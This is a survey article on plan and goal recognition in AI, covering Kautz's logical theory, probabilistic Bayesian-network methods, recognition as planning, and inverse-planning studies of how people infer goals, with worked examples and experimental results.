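# Plan recognition: inferring an agent's plan from its observed actions

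## Deducing a plan from a library of known plans, 1978 to 1991

Plan recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal and plan from some of its actions, such as a cook taking out a pan or a computer user copying a file. The goal is the state of affairs the agent is trying to bring about, and the plan is the set of actions by which it means to do so. Planning is the reverse problem of finding actions that would achieve a given goal. Since the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers have wanted plan recognition for programs that follow stories, hold conversations, or notice when a user is doing something inefficiently.

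*Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) uses an example to show why a robot must recognize the plan behind a question to answer it properly. A person asks the robot whether it has a watch. If the person has just glanced at a bare wrist, the robot should give the time. If the person has been arguing with a friend about which watches robots prefer, it should give the make of its watch.

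Plan recognition usually starts with a plan library, a stored description of the known plans and the steps in each. The observer then tries to find the plans in the library that contain the observed actions.

How hard this is depends partly on whether the agent wants the observer to succeed. In keyhole recognition the agent is not acting so as to be understood, either because it does not know about the observer or because it does not care. In intended recognition the agent shapes its actions so that the observer will understand them, as speakers ordinarily do. Both terms date from a 1981 report by Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who were working on question-answering systems. People who use such systems, as Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, put it, expect a response to goals and plans they have not stated. (There is also the agent who tries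 to hide its plans. Blaylock found very little research on that case.)

Allen and his doctoral student Henry Kautz published a general logical theory of the problem in 1986. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (Kautz, 1987) develops it at length. The theory concentrates on keyhole recognition and assumes that the observer knows the domain completely and that the agent's plans are correct.

### Recognition before 1986

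Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, were among the first to use the phrase "plan recognition". Their program, BELIEVER, was meant as a psychological theory of how people understand the actions of others, and they supported it with experiments. Subjects read a description of one person's actions. The experimenters interrupted at various points and asked them to summarize it, say what the person was trying to do, or predict what would happen next. Summaries often included actions that the description had left out but that a reader would expect. When the evidence was thin, subjects gave one vague answer, along the lines of "John is getting something to eat", instead of listing the alternatives, and revised it as they read on.

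BELIEVER fetched a single plan from memory, compared each new action with it, and ran special repair routines when an action did not fit. Blaylock notes that nobody ever specified how the program should choose among possible repairs.

Other researchers used other methods. Eugene Charniak treated recognition as a search for an explanation. Given a story in which John goes to the store, walks down the aisle and picks up the milk, his program could assume a shopping trip, because a shopping trip would imply those events. Karen Huff and Victor Lesser parsed a programmer's commands like a sentence, using a grammar in which "update the source code" expands into editing, compiling and checking the results. Allen and Perrault wrote rules of likely inference, and Allen studied exchanges at the information booth of a Toronto train station. In one, a traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and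 the clerk infers that the traveller means to board and gives the gate as well as the time. Under one of Allen's rules, if someone wants a condition to hold, and that condition is a precondition of some action, they may want to perform the action. The program used numerical scores to choose which chains of such guesses to follow.

Kautz and Allen complained that earlier approaches forced the observer to commit too early to one interpretation. This was not quite fair to all of them, since Michael Genesereth's advisor program for the algebra system MACSYMA, for instance, asked the user when the evidence was ambiguous. Kautz also had a broader objection, which applied even to Allen's own rules. They defined a space of possible inferences but gave the observer little basis for choosing among them, or for deciding what to conclude when the situation really was ambiguous. He wanted a theory that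 specified which conclusions the observations justify, given fully stated assumptions. If several plans fit, the observer should conclude whatever they have in common.

Kautz acknowledged that his theory describes ideal reasoning. His observer holds all of the simplest hypotheses at once, whereas Schmidt and colleagues had found that their human subjects held one at a time.

### Why "got a gun" proves nothing

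The theory requires the plan library to be written as logical axioms that record how types of action are related. One type can be a kind of another, as making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles, or a step of another, as making noodles is a step of making a pasta dish. A special type, End, covers top-level plans, which agents carry out for their own sake and not as steps of something larger.

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) introduces its theory with a library of four top-level plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Their steps are as follows, where the arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and s1(x) and s2(x) stand for the steps of plan x.

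```
GoHiking(x)    →  GoToWoods(s1(x))
Hunt(x)        →  GetGun(s1(x)) ∧ GoToWoods(s2(x))
RobBank(x)     →  GetGun(s1(x)) ∧ GoToBank(s2(x))
CashCheque(x)  →  GoToBank(s1(x))
```

Now suppose the observer learns that someone got a gun. The observer cannot deduce a hunt, "a hunt or a robbery", or even that any top-level plan is under way, because every arrow runs from a plan to its steps. All four axioms hold in a world where someone gets a gun and nothing else ever happens.

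Making the implications run both ways does not help much. Suppose a robbery occurs exactly when its two steps occur. An observer who sees someone get a gun and someone go to a bank still lacks the premise that these events are steps of the same plan. A stronger rule, that a robbery occurs whenever someone gets a gun and goes to a bank, would wrongly count a man who cashes a cheque on his way to a hunting trip as a robber. It would also make the observer wait for every step before concluding anything, although much of the point of plan recognition is to predict the steps still to come.

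### Closing the world

What licenses the step from the gun to "hunting or robbery" is the belief that the library is complete. Kautz splits this closed-world assumption into parts. One part, exhaustiveness, holds that the known ways of doing an action are the only ways: if spaghetti and fettucini are the only noodles in the library, then anyone making noodles is making one or the other. Another part, which he labels "component/use", holds that every action serves a known purpose, so that it is either a top-level plan or a step of some plan in the library. For the gun it reads:

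```
GetGun(x)  →  [x is step s1 of some Hunt]  or  [x is step s1 of some RobBank]
```

Adding this sentence makes "hunting or robbery" follow from "got a gun" by ordinary deduction. A supporting assumption is that two types of action never overlap unless the library contains something that is both. For example, no pasta dish counts as a meat dish unless the library includes one that is both, such as meat ravioli.

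Kautz did not want these sentences to look like conveniences, so he derived them from circumscription, a general method that John McCarthy had published in 1980. To circumscribe a property is to assume that it belongs to no more things than the facts require. If a description of some blocks on a table gives no reason to think that anything sits on block B, one circumscribes "on" and concludes that B is clear. In symbols, let S[p] be the facts about a property p, and let S[q] be the same facts with q written in place of p. Circumscribing p adds this to the facts:

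```
for every q:  if S[q] holds and everything that is q is also p,
              then everything that is p is also q
```

So no smaller property could satisfy the same facts as p. In Kautz's small example, the only fact is "A is p or B is p". If A is p, then the property of being A satisfies this fact and fits inside p, so nothing except A can be p. The same argument works for B. Exactly one thing is therefore p, either A or B, but the fact does not determine which. This conclusion has the same form as "hunting or robbery". A further fact can overturn conclusions of this kind.

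Circumscribing the library makes every type of action except End as rare as the axioms allow. An event then occurs only if it is a top-level plan or a direct or indirect step of one, which is the component/use assumption. Kautz gives proofs that each closed-world assumption matches a particular circumscription of the library, though one direction of the proofs relies on a general claim about circumscription that he thought true but had not proved. Circumscription quantifies over all properties q, and no general mechanical procedure exists for picking the useful ones. With this result, Kautz could replace the circumscription of a plan library with ordinary sentences derived from the axioms by a simple rule.

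### The bank, and the simplicity assumption

Suppose the observer next learns that the agent went to the bank. By the closed-world assumption, the trip is part of a robbery or of cashing a cheque. The observer still cannot deduce a robbery, even though it is the only plan that would explain both the gun and the trip, because the agent could have the gun for a hunt and have gone to the bank to cash a cheque.

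To rule that out Kautz adds the simplicity assumption: the agent is pursuing as few separate top-level plans as the observations allow. In this case one plan is enough, so the observer assumes that any two top-level plans are identical:

```
End(x) ∧ End(y)  →  x = y
```

The plan containing the gun is now the same as the plan containing the bank trip. It must be a robbery, because a single plan cannot be both a hunt and a robbery, or both a hunt and a cheque-cashing. If the observer knows that the agent is not robbing the bank, no single plan is consistent with the observations. The observer then assumes at most two plans, and deduces that the agent is hunting and also cashing a cheque. In general, the observer tries "none", "at most one", "at most two" and so on, and keeps the first assumption that is consistent with everything else.

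A transcript at the back of Kautz's thesis shows his Lisp program working through the same case. The program builds one small graph for the gun, with hunting and robbery as alternatives, and another for the bank trip, with robbery and cashing a cheque. It then tries all four pairings, and only robbery with robbery matches.

The circumscriptions that yield the closed-world assumptions do not yield the simplicity assumption. They compare sets by inclusion, so one set is smaller than another only if the other contains it. By that measure, a world with hunt A and errand B is no larger than a world with robbery C, since neither set contains the other. The simplicity assumption requires comparing the number of members in each set.

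### Predicting without identifying

The observer often does not need to know which plan the agent is following. In Kautz's cooking library, every pasta dish includes making noodles, making sauce and boiling the noodles. If the observer knows only that the cook is making noodles, they could be fettucini or spaghetti. Only pasta dishes in the library involve making noodles, so the observer can still deduce that the cook is making a pasta dish and will boil the noodles. BELIEVER would have had to pick a dish, or settle for a vague one, and revise the choice later.

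More evidence narrows the set of possible plans. If the kitchen has no cream, the cook can't make Alfredo sauce, which the only fettucini dish requires, so the noodles are spaghetti. If the cook then makes marinara sauce, it could be for spaghetti or chicken, but under the simplicity assumption the sauce and the noodles belong to the same dish, spaghetti marinara.

In a second set of examples, the agent has more than one plan in progress, a case that the earlier "focus" heuristics handled badly. A computer user copies the file foo to bar, copies jack to sprat, and then deletes foo. The library has two plans that begin with a copy. One renames a file by copying it and deleting the original. The other modifies a file by copying it as a backup, editing the original and deleting the backup. Each plan contains only one copy, so the two copies must belong to separate plans. The deletion cannot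 go with the copying of jack, because the file names do not match under either plan. It must go with the copying of foo, as part of a renaming, since a modification would have deleted bar. The observer concludes that the user has renamed foo and is either renaming or modifying jack. A help system can then point out that a single "move" command would have renamed foo.

All this evidence consists of worked examples, which show that the deductions are the ones a sensible reader would want. Kautz did not measure how often the assumptions hold for real cooks or users.

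### Why not abduction, or probability

By 1991 Kautz's deductive approach had two serious rivals, and he argued against both. Abduction, the method Charniak had used, looks for a plan that would logically imply the observations. Kautz objected that even a perfectly informed observer often cannot find one. Suppose the library contains the plan of getting food by buying it at a supermarket, and the agent walks to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan implies going to some supermarket, but not to that particular one, and not on foot. For abduction to work, the explanation must be allowed to include extra assumptions, such as "the agent is on foot", but not to assume the observation itself. Jerry Hobbs and Mark Stickel did this by giving each assumption a cost and looking for the lowest-cost explanation, but Kautz replied that no one had a principled account of where the costs come from or how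 to combine them. Deduction avoids the problem because it starts from the observation and doesn't need to derive it.

His case against probability was more qualified. He granted that probability has a major advantage, which is that it can express that some plans are more common than others. He also pointed out that it still relies on closed-world assumptions, since a standard probabilistic analysis begins with a list of hypotheses that exclude one another and cover every case.

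The thesis also shows how close the two approaches are. If exactly one plan is under way, all plans are equally probable beforehand, and each can unfold in only one way, then a plan gives the observations probability 1 if it contains all of them and 0 otherwise. The most probable plans are therefore exactly those that cover the evidence. If several independent plans can be under way at once, the probability of a combination is the product of its members' probabilities, so among combinations that cover the evidence, those with fewer plans are more probable. The simplicity assumption is thus roughly equivalent to choosing the most probable explanation when all plans are considered equally likely.

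Kautz stayed with logic mainly because plans have parameters (which file, which shop, at what time), so a library describes infinitely many of them. Probability can rank hypotheses only once someone has supplied them. The probabilistic methods of the day needed an element for every possible plan, whereas deduction infers the parameters along with the plan. He also saw no good rule for when to accept a probable hypothesis as true, because his analysis yielded only relative probabilities. His argument about parameters was a judgement about the tools available around 1990, so it was open to revision as they improved.

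### What the theory leaves out

Kautz designed his programs to compute less than the theory justifies. The full set of justified conclusions is infinite, and the simplicity assumption depends on testing whether a set of sentences is consistent, which no algorithm can do in every case. The programs therefore work upward from each observation to the top-level plans, merge the results where they can, and skip most reasoning back down from plans to steps. As a result, they miss the inference that the cook without cream must be making spaghetti. They can also group observations that do not belong together, though they can usually recover if a later observation reveals the inconsistency.

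Recognition can also be slow, because there can be on the order of 2ⁿ ways to sort n observations into plans. Kautz suggested also assuming that each new action continues the plan the agent worked on most recently, whenever possible, which reduces the number of groupings to about n. His examples ran in a few seconds, but a decade later Blaylock still counted exponential running time among the theory's main defects.

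Kautz admits that the theory itself has limits. It cannot represent the agent's beliefs, and it handles mistakes crudely, by treating an action that fits no other plan as a plan called Error. It also assumes that someone has already turned raw movements into descriptions such as "making noodles". The notion of a top-level plan may be weak too, since one can nearly always ask what a plan is for. Kautz remarks that "stay alive" is perhaps the only real top-level plan.

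Kautz also admitted more important limitations. His theory gives likely and unlikely plans equal weight, which became the main criticism from researchers who favored probabilistic methods. People get guns and visit banks on the same day far more often than they rob banks, but the theory cannot take this into account. Kautz conceded that in some domains a list of every plan that fits is too weak, and the observer needs the most likely one.

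Kautz's observer can recognise only plans built from the library. Allen's earlier rules had constructed new plans by chaining together preconditions and effects. Kautz deliberately gave this up because chaining generates infinitely many candidates and he had no way to control the search. He defended the restriction by saying that recognition is mostly about stereotyped behaviour, and that making sense of a truly new plan is closer to learning. The restriction is reasonable for recipes and file commands, but it means that somebody must write down in advance every way of reaching every goal. Blaylock describes this work as slow and painstaking, and each new domain needs a new library.

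## Adding probabilities and replacing the library with a planner, 1989 to 2010

Kautz's theory gives every plan equal weight, which probabilities can correct. *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, by Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman (1989), already used them to recognise the plans of characters in stories. The need for a handwritten library lasted until Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner (2009) showed in *Plan Recognition as Planning* that an ordinary planning program could replace it.

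### When two plans are likelier than one

Probabilistic recognition rests on Bayes' rule. For a goal G and observations O:

```
P(G | O)  =  P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)
```

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observations if the agent has that goal. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observations. P(O) is the same for every goal, so the observer can compare two goals by multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood.

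Take the agent who gets a gun and goes to a bank. Under the simplicity assumption the observer deduces a robbery. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that on a given day this person robs a bank with probability 0.00001, goes hunting with probability 0.01 and cashes a cheque with probability 0.1, and that the last two are independent. A robbery includes both observed steps, so its likelihood is 1. A hunt combined with a cheque also includes both, so its likelihood is 1 too. Only the priors differ:

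```
robbery:             1 × 0.00001     =  0.00001
hunt and cheque:     1 × 0.01 × 0.1  =  0.001
```

The two innocent plans together are 100 times as likely as robbery, so the probability of robbery is about 1%. The bank trip still makes robbery more likely than it was before. When only the gun had been observed, hunting was 1,000 times as likely as robbery. The trip reduces that ratio to 100 because every robber goes to a bank, but only one hunter in ten does.

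Kautz had noticed that preferring fewer plans is a good rule when all plans are equally common. Peter van Beek, in *An Investigation of Probabilistic Interpretations of Heuristics in Plan Recognition*, worked out when this rule and three similar ones pick the most probable plan. If the library is complete, they do so only when every two plans that share a step are equally likely. Hunting and robbery both involve a gun, and robbery and cashing a cheque both involve a bank, so all three would have to be equally common. Background knowledge also matters. If the agent with a gun at the bank is a police officer, two separate errands may be a better explanation than robbery. If the agent campaigns against vivisection, and so presumably does not hunt, robbery looks more likely again.

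### Building the network, and finding the numbers

Charniak and Goldman used Bayesian networks to do such calculations for a whole story. Each node in a network is a statement that may be true or false, and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) describes rules that build a network from a store of general facts. A program then computes the most probable plans. This partly answers Kautz's objection that probability can rank hypotheses only once someone has supplied them, because the rules supply the hypotheses.

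The program adds hypotheses a few at a time to keep the network small. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990) gives the example "Jack went to the liquor-store". The hypothesis that Jack is shopping is probable enough to keep, so the program adds the nodes for a plan to buy liquor. It does not expand hypotheses it has rejected.

Charniak and Goldman also asked why people draw conclusions from stories that they would not draw from the same facts in life. If a story mentions a rope in a closet and then says that Jack killed himself, readers infer that he used the rope. They would be much less sure about a real person, since houses are full of objects that play no part in anyone's plans. Charniak and Goldman traced the difference to one number in the network, the prior probability that the object in view is the one used in the plan. When this prior equals the probability that an arbitrary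 object is a rope, seeing the rope roughly doubles the probability that the plan involved one. Above that point, the effect grows roughly in proportion to the prior.

Writers raise this number by being selective. If they are k times as likely to mention an object that plays a part in a plan as to mention any other object, then by Bayes' rule an object they mention is k times as likely to play a part. In this respect, reading a story is closer to intended recognition than to keyhole recognition, because the writer chose the evidence for the reader.

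The difficulty is getting the probabilities. Charniak and Goldman wanted to collect statistics but admitted they had no idea how. In their 1993 article on the method, they argued that a network needs only a modest set of numbers. Van Beek replied that even a modest set may not exist. One probability in the article is 1 divided by the number of liquor stores, and he asked which liquor stores to count. He also doubted the networks' assumption that plans are independent. If he goes to the plaza near his house to rent a video, he is more likely to buy a pizza, because the pizza shop is there too.

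His objection is strongest when two explanations are close in probability. If robbery, hunting and cashing a cheque each had a prior of one half, robbery alone and the two errands alone would be equally probable, and the smallest change in a prior could break the tie. But with the invented numbers in the earlier example, the innocent explanation would still be more probable if any one prior were wrong by a factor of ten. Rough numbers are often enough to show that bank robbery is rare. Some domains also have records that can be used to estimate priors, such as which courses students in a given programme take.

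A more immediate obstacle was that the 1989 story program, although it worked, evaluated its networks too slowly to be practical. Pynadath and Wellman (2000), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, pointed out that the networks suit a particular set of events, as in a short story. If an observer keeps watching, the observations accumulate until the calculation becomes intractable.

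### Evidence from what the agent has not done

Goldman later worked at Honeywell with Christopher Geib and Christopher Miller on software to help operators handle industrial emergencies. Such software has to follow an agent over time, and it may also act itself. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) therefore starts from how an agent carries out plans.

In their model, the agent first adopts some goals and picks a method for each from a library. These choices determine a pending set, the actions the agent could do right now. After the agent does one of them, that action leaves the set, any action whose earlier steps are now complete joins it, and the agent chooses again. The observer considers every way this process could have produced the observed actions and weighs each by its probability. This requires knowing how likely the agent is to adopt each goal, choose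 each method, and pick each pending action next.

Interleaved plans need no special treatment, because the pending set contains the next steps of all the agent's plans. In the running example, a space station operator may want more power, more oxygen or a higher temperature. If the operator opens access panel 1 and then checks the temperature, the observer infers that the operator certainly wants to raise the temperature, and wants power and oxygen with probability 0.66 each. The next action will almost certainly be starting generator B or turning up the thermostat, with probability 0.47 each.

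The same machinery lets the observer learn from an action that fails to appear. Opening panel 1 and starting generator B are the whole of one method for getting more power. They are also the first two steps of a method for getting more oxygen, whose last step is to start the oxygen generator. Suppose the operator does these two things and then turns to the temperature:

| Latest action | Probability of wanting power | Probability of wanting oxygen |
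|---|---|---|
| Starts generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Checks the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Turns up the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The probabilities in a row can add up to more than 1 because the operator may want both. If the operator were following the oxygen plan, starting the oxygen generator would have been pending all along, so that plan becomes less believable each time the operator does something else. Earlier systems could not reason this way because they could represent that an action had happened, or that it never would, but not that it had not happened yet.

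Context changes the prior probabilities. In one version of the example, the operator wants more power exactly when someone is preparing a spacewalk. Once the observer knows about the spacewalk, the probability of the power goal rises from 0.5 to 1, and the actions that serve it become more likely before the operator acts. Goldman and colleagues also drop Kautz's strict distinction between top-level plans and steps. Control-room operators often glance at a reading when they have nothing else to do. If the model allows for this, a temperature check no longer proves that the operator means to change the temperature.

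Goldman and colleagues' treatment of the observer's own actions matters most for a program that helps the agent. Suppose plans p and q both begin with action a, and only p continues with b. After seeing a, the observer gives each plan a probability of 0.67. If the agent then does b, p becomes certain and q falls to 0.33, because p already explains a. But if the program does b for the agent, both probabilities stay at 0.67. The program's action is not evidence of what the agent wants, though it does make the next step of p possible. An assistant that didn't distinguish its own actions from the agent's would treat its help as proof that it had guessed right. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causal intervention, in which setting a variable from outside cuts its links to its usual causes.

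They ran all these examples on a prototype but did not claim it was efficient, and they reported no tests on real operators. Their observer still needs a plan library, which now includes probabilities.

### Asking a planner instead

Planning programs had improved a great deal by 2009. A planner takes a goal and a domain, which consists of the facts that can hold, the initial situation, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. An optimal planner finds a sequence of actions that achieves the goal at the lowest total cost.

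Ramírez and Geffner give the observer a domain and a list of possible goals instead of a library. A goal survives if at least one of its cheapest plans contains the observed actions in the observed order, possibly with other actions in between. The idea is that a perfectly rational agent would only ever follow a cheapest plan. To avoid listing all these plans, they add a marker to the domain for each observation. The planner can collect the markers only by performing the observed actions in order. It then works out the cost of the goal twice, once alone and once with the markers as extra goals:

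```
G survives  if and only if  cost(G) = cost(G together with the observations)
```

In their worked example, an agent rearranges a tower of six lettered blocks, S, T, A, R, E and Y from top to bottom, to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees three of its moves: it lifts T off A, lifts R off E, and later picks T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. If the plan must include the observed moves, "year" and "yeast" take more than 14. "Year", for example, has no T, so picking T up again is wasted effort. "Tray" still takes 14, so the agent must be spelling "tray".

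Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on hundreds of problems in each of four domains: block words, navigating a network of rooms, moving through a grid with locked cells, and delivering packages. They compared the exact test with two shortcuts. One uses a fast planner that may not find an optimal plan. The other does no search and uses a simplified version of the problem to estimate which goals fit most of the observations.

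Block words was the hardest domain for the two shortcuts, the search-free estimate and the fast planner. With about 20 possible words, the exact method took between 1,190 and 1,420 seconds per problem on average, and the search-free estimate took less than 0.4 seconds. The estimate's agreement with the exact method, measured as the number of goals both kept divided by the number either kept, was 76% when the observer saw a tenth of the agent's actions, 84% when it saw half, and 94% when it saw them all. The fast planner took 8 to 24 seconds and agreed with the exact method less than the search-free estimate did, except when the observer saw every action. In the network of rooms, both shortcuts agreed with the exact method completely once the observer had seen 30% of the actions.

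These figures measure how well the shortcuts imitate the exact method, not how well any of the methods would recognise the goals of real agents. Every observation came from an optimal plan, so the exact method could never reject the true goal, but it could leave too many others as candidates. In block words, it kept about 10 of the 20 words after a tenth of the actions, and 1.2 on average after all of them.

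Using a planner is at least as general as using a library. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner 2016, written in 2009) shows how to translate a library into a planning domain in which every action has zero cost. Every plan in the library then has the lowest possible cost, so the cost test rules none of them out. With an ordinary domain, the observer can also recognise a plan that nobody has written down, as long as its actions are known.

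The closed-world assumption still applies. Somebody has to describe all the actions and list all the goals, and a goal missing from the list can never be the answer. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, add that this early work recognised goals rather than plans, despite its title.

### Ranking goals by how much they explain

The 2009 method filters goals but does not weigh them, and it has no tolerance for mistakes. If the agent takes one unnecessary step, the method can reject every goal on the list. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a likelihood. Let D be the cost of the cheapest plan for G that complies with the observations, minus the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. Then:

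```
P(O | G)  =  1 / (1 + exp(b × D))
```

The formula assumes that the probabilities of complying and of not complying each fall exponentially with cost, and scales them to add up to 1. The positive number b sets how rational the agent is. Cost hardly matters when b is close to 0, and the agent makes fewer high-cost choices as b grows. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior for each goal. Psychologists were using this form of noisy rationality at the same time to model how people judge one another.

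Comparing complying with not complying can separate goals that the 2009 test, which compared complying with the best plan overall, could not. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move only up, down or sideways, and its first move is up. Three goals lie above it, one straight ahead and the others off to the left and right. All three have a shortest plan that begins by going up, so the 2009 test cannot tell them apart. For the side goals, the agent could have started sideways without lengthening its path, so D is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. For the goal straight ahead, starting any other way adds at least two moves, so D is 2. With b = 1 the likelihood is then 0.88, which makes the move up stronger evidence for that goal than for the other two.

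The authors' main illustration is a "noisy walk" on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and ends up at E, one of six possible goals. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1, and diagonal moves cost √2. The path is not a shortest path to any of the goals, so the 2009 method would reject them all. After step 6, the cheapest way to reach goal A while complying with the path costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The cheapest way that does not comply costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. So D is about 3.17 for A. For goal C it is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With b set to 1 for illustration:

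```
goal A:  1 / (1 + exp(3.17))  ≈  0.04
goal C:  1 / (1 + exp(0.83))  ≈  0.30
```

If the two goals had equal priors, C is now about seven and a half times as likely as A. With b = 3 it would be about a thousand times as likely, so the observer's confidence depends a good deal on the choice of b. In the paper's run, A, B and C lead until step 3, C and D lead after step 7, and only E is left after step 11.

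The method runs a planner twice for each goal, and any standard planner will do. Ramírez and Geffner tested it in six domains, with 15 problems at each level of observation, and counted how often the true goal was among those ranked most likely. In the block words domain, an optimal planner scored 100% at every level, though an average of six words tied for first place when only a tenth of the actions were observed. The optimal planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem, while a greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took under a minute. The greedy planner scored 0% with a tenth of the actions observed and 73% with all of them.

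The paper describes the greedy planner as not far behind in quality, which is accurate for most of the other domains but overstates its performance in block words. The planner probably did poorly there because the formula depends on the difference between two costs, and a planner that overestimates each by a different amount can get the difference badly wrong. Giving the same planner four minutes per problem to keep improving its plans raised its score in block words to 75% with a tenth of the actions observed, and to 100% when more were observed. The tests were also easier than the noisy walk suggests, because the hidden plans were again optimal in four of the six domains.

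Ramírez and Geffner concede that their likelihood is flawed because it depends only on the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not, without adding up the alternatives. Suppose a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost, and only one of them fits the observations. The two costs are then equal, so D is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. But if the agent is equally likely to choose any of the four, it should be 0.25. The approximation is reasonable when one plan costs much less than the rest, and poor on something like an open grid, where many routes have the same length. A 2016 method by Shirin Sohrabi and others compares several good plans for each goal instead of one. The 2010 method also assumes that actions always have their expected effects and that both agent and observer know the initial situation completely.

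## People and language models as goal recognisers, 2009 to 2026

The planner-based methods work out how an agent would pursue each goal and compare that with what the agent did. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people do the same, an idea they called inverse planning. They showed people animations of a dot moving through a maze, asked where it was going, and compared the answers with the predictions of several models.

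They described each maze as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the effects and cost or reward of each action. The agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Staying put or moving straight has a cost of 1, moving diagonally has a cost of √2, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. An MDP can also represent actions with uncertain results, such as a golf shot, but every move in these mazes succeeds.

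The agent is noisily rational. If C is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then going on to goal G, then:

```
P(a | s, G)  is proportional to  exp(−b × C)
```

A larger b means a more rational agent, as in Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula. With b = 2, an action that adds 1 to the total cost is about a seventh as likely as the best one. Here the noise affects every step, whereas the 2010 formula compares two whole plans. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

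The models make different assumptions about goals. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. Under M1 she has one fixed goal, so the turn can only be noise. Under M2 her goal can change after any step, so she may have changed her mind. Under M3 she can have a subgoal on the way to her final goal, so she may have gone down the street to post a letter first. Baker and colleagues compared these models with a heuristic, H, which uses only the last move and favours whichever goal the agent moved towards. H is mathematically equivalent to M2 with a goal that can change freely after every step.

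### The shortcut not taken

In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues told 16 participants they would watch intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal in its maze. Letters marked the three possible goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, between the starting point and these two goals, and in some mazes it had a gap.

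When the wall was solid, going round the top was the shortest way to both A and B, and people rated the two goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, an agent heading for B could have gone straight through, and people who saw the agent go round rated B much less likely. The agent's moves were the same in both mazes, so people were drawing a conclusion from the shortcut it had not taken, as inverse planning predicts.

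In most trials, however, the agent's last move points towards its goal, so H does nearly as well as the full theory. Their predictions differ at the tenth and eleventh steps in the mazes with a gap, and M2 was the only model that matched people at both. By the tenth step, an agent that has gone round the wall is moving in a direction that fits A and B equally. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered the detour, while H rated the two nearly the same. If the agent then turned towards B, people, M2 and H all switched to B, but M3 switched only weakly and M1 still favoured A.

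The second experiment had 16 participants and 95 animations. People watched a whole path and then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier, marked point. Their answers varied with the position of that point. M1 and M3 cannot reproduce this because they infer a single final goal for the whole path, and therefore the same goal at every point. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that asking about earlier points may itself have encouraged people to think of changing goals.

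The third experiment asked 23 people to predict what an agent would do next. They saw up to four examples of its paths to a goal, then chose between a direct and an indirect path from a new starting point. They expected the indirect path more strongly when the earlier detours were long and when paths from different starting points passed through the same square. The same reasoning applies to a colleague who goes a few blocks out of her way on the walk home from work. The detour may mean nothing, but if she passes the same spot when she walks home from the doctor's, she probably has an errand there.

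The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings:

| Experiment | M1: fixed goal | M2: changing goal | M3: subgoals | H: last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2: earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3: next path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The third row is not quite a fair comparison, because M2 and H were not designed to predict new paths and Baker and colleagues had to extend them. Different models also did best in different experiments, which is a slight problem for the theory. Baker and colleagues propose that people choose the kind of goal that best accounts for all the behaviour they have seen in a given setting. To support this, they calculated how well each model explained the agents' movements, without using anybody's ratings. M2 did best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third.

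The evidence for inverse planning is good within these mazes, but the mazes are very simple. In the first two experiments, people had only three goals to choose from, all visible, and they already knew that the dot was an intelligent agent. Because people had to rate every goal, the task cannot show whether they would consider several goals without prompting, and Schmidt's subjects in the 1970s seemed to hold only one hypothesis at a time.

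### When the plan itself is bad

All these models assume an agent that knows the best route but sometimes fails to follow it. People often go wrong earlier, while they are still planning, so *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent whose planning is limited. The agent searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly chosen limit, heads for the most promising state it has found, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

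One of their mazes contains coloured gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, but then can't reach the other keys it needs. An observer who uses Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula has to rule out the blue gem, since no plan that includes these actions can reach it. If the observer instead models the agent as a short-sighted planner, the mistake is evidence for the blue gem, because a short-sighted agent that wanted that gem would make it.

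The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, and it extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end. This saves a lot of computation because the observer doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

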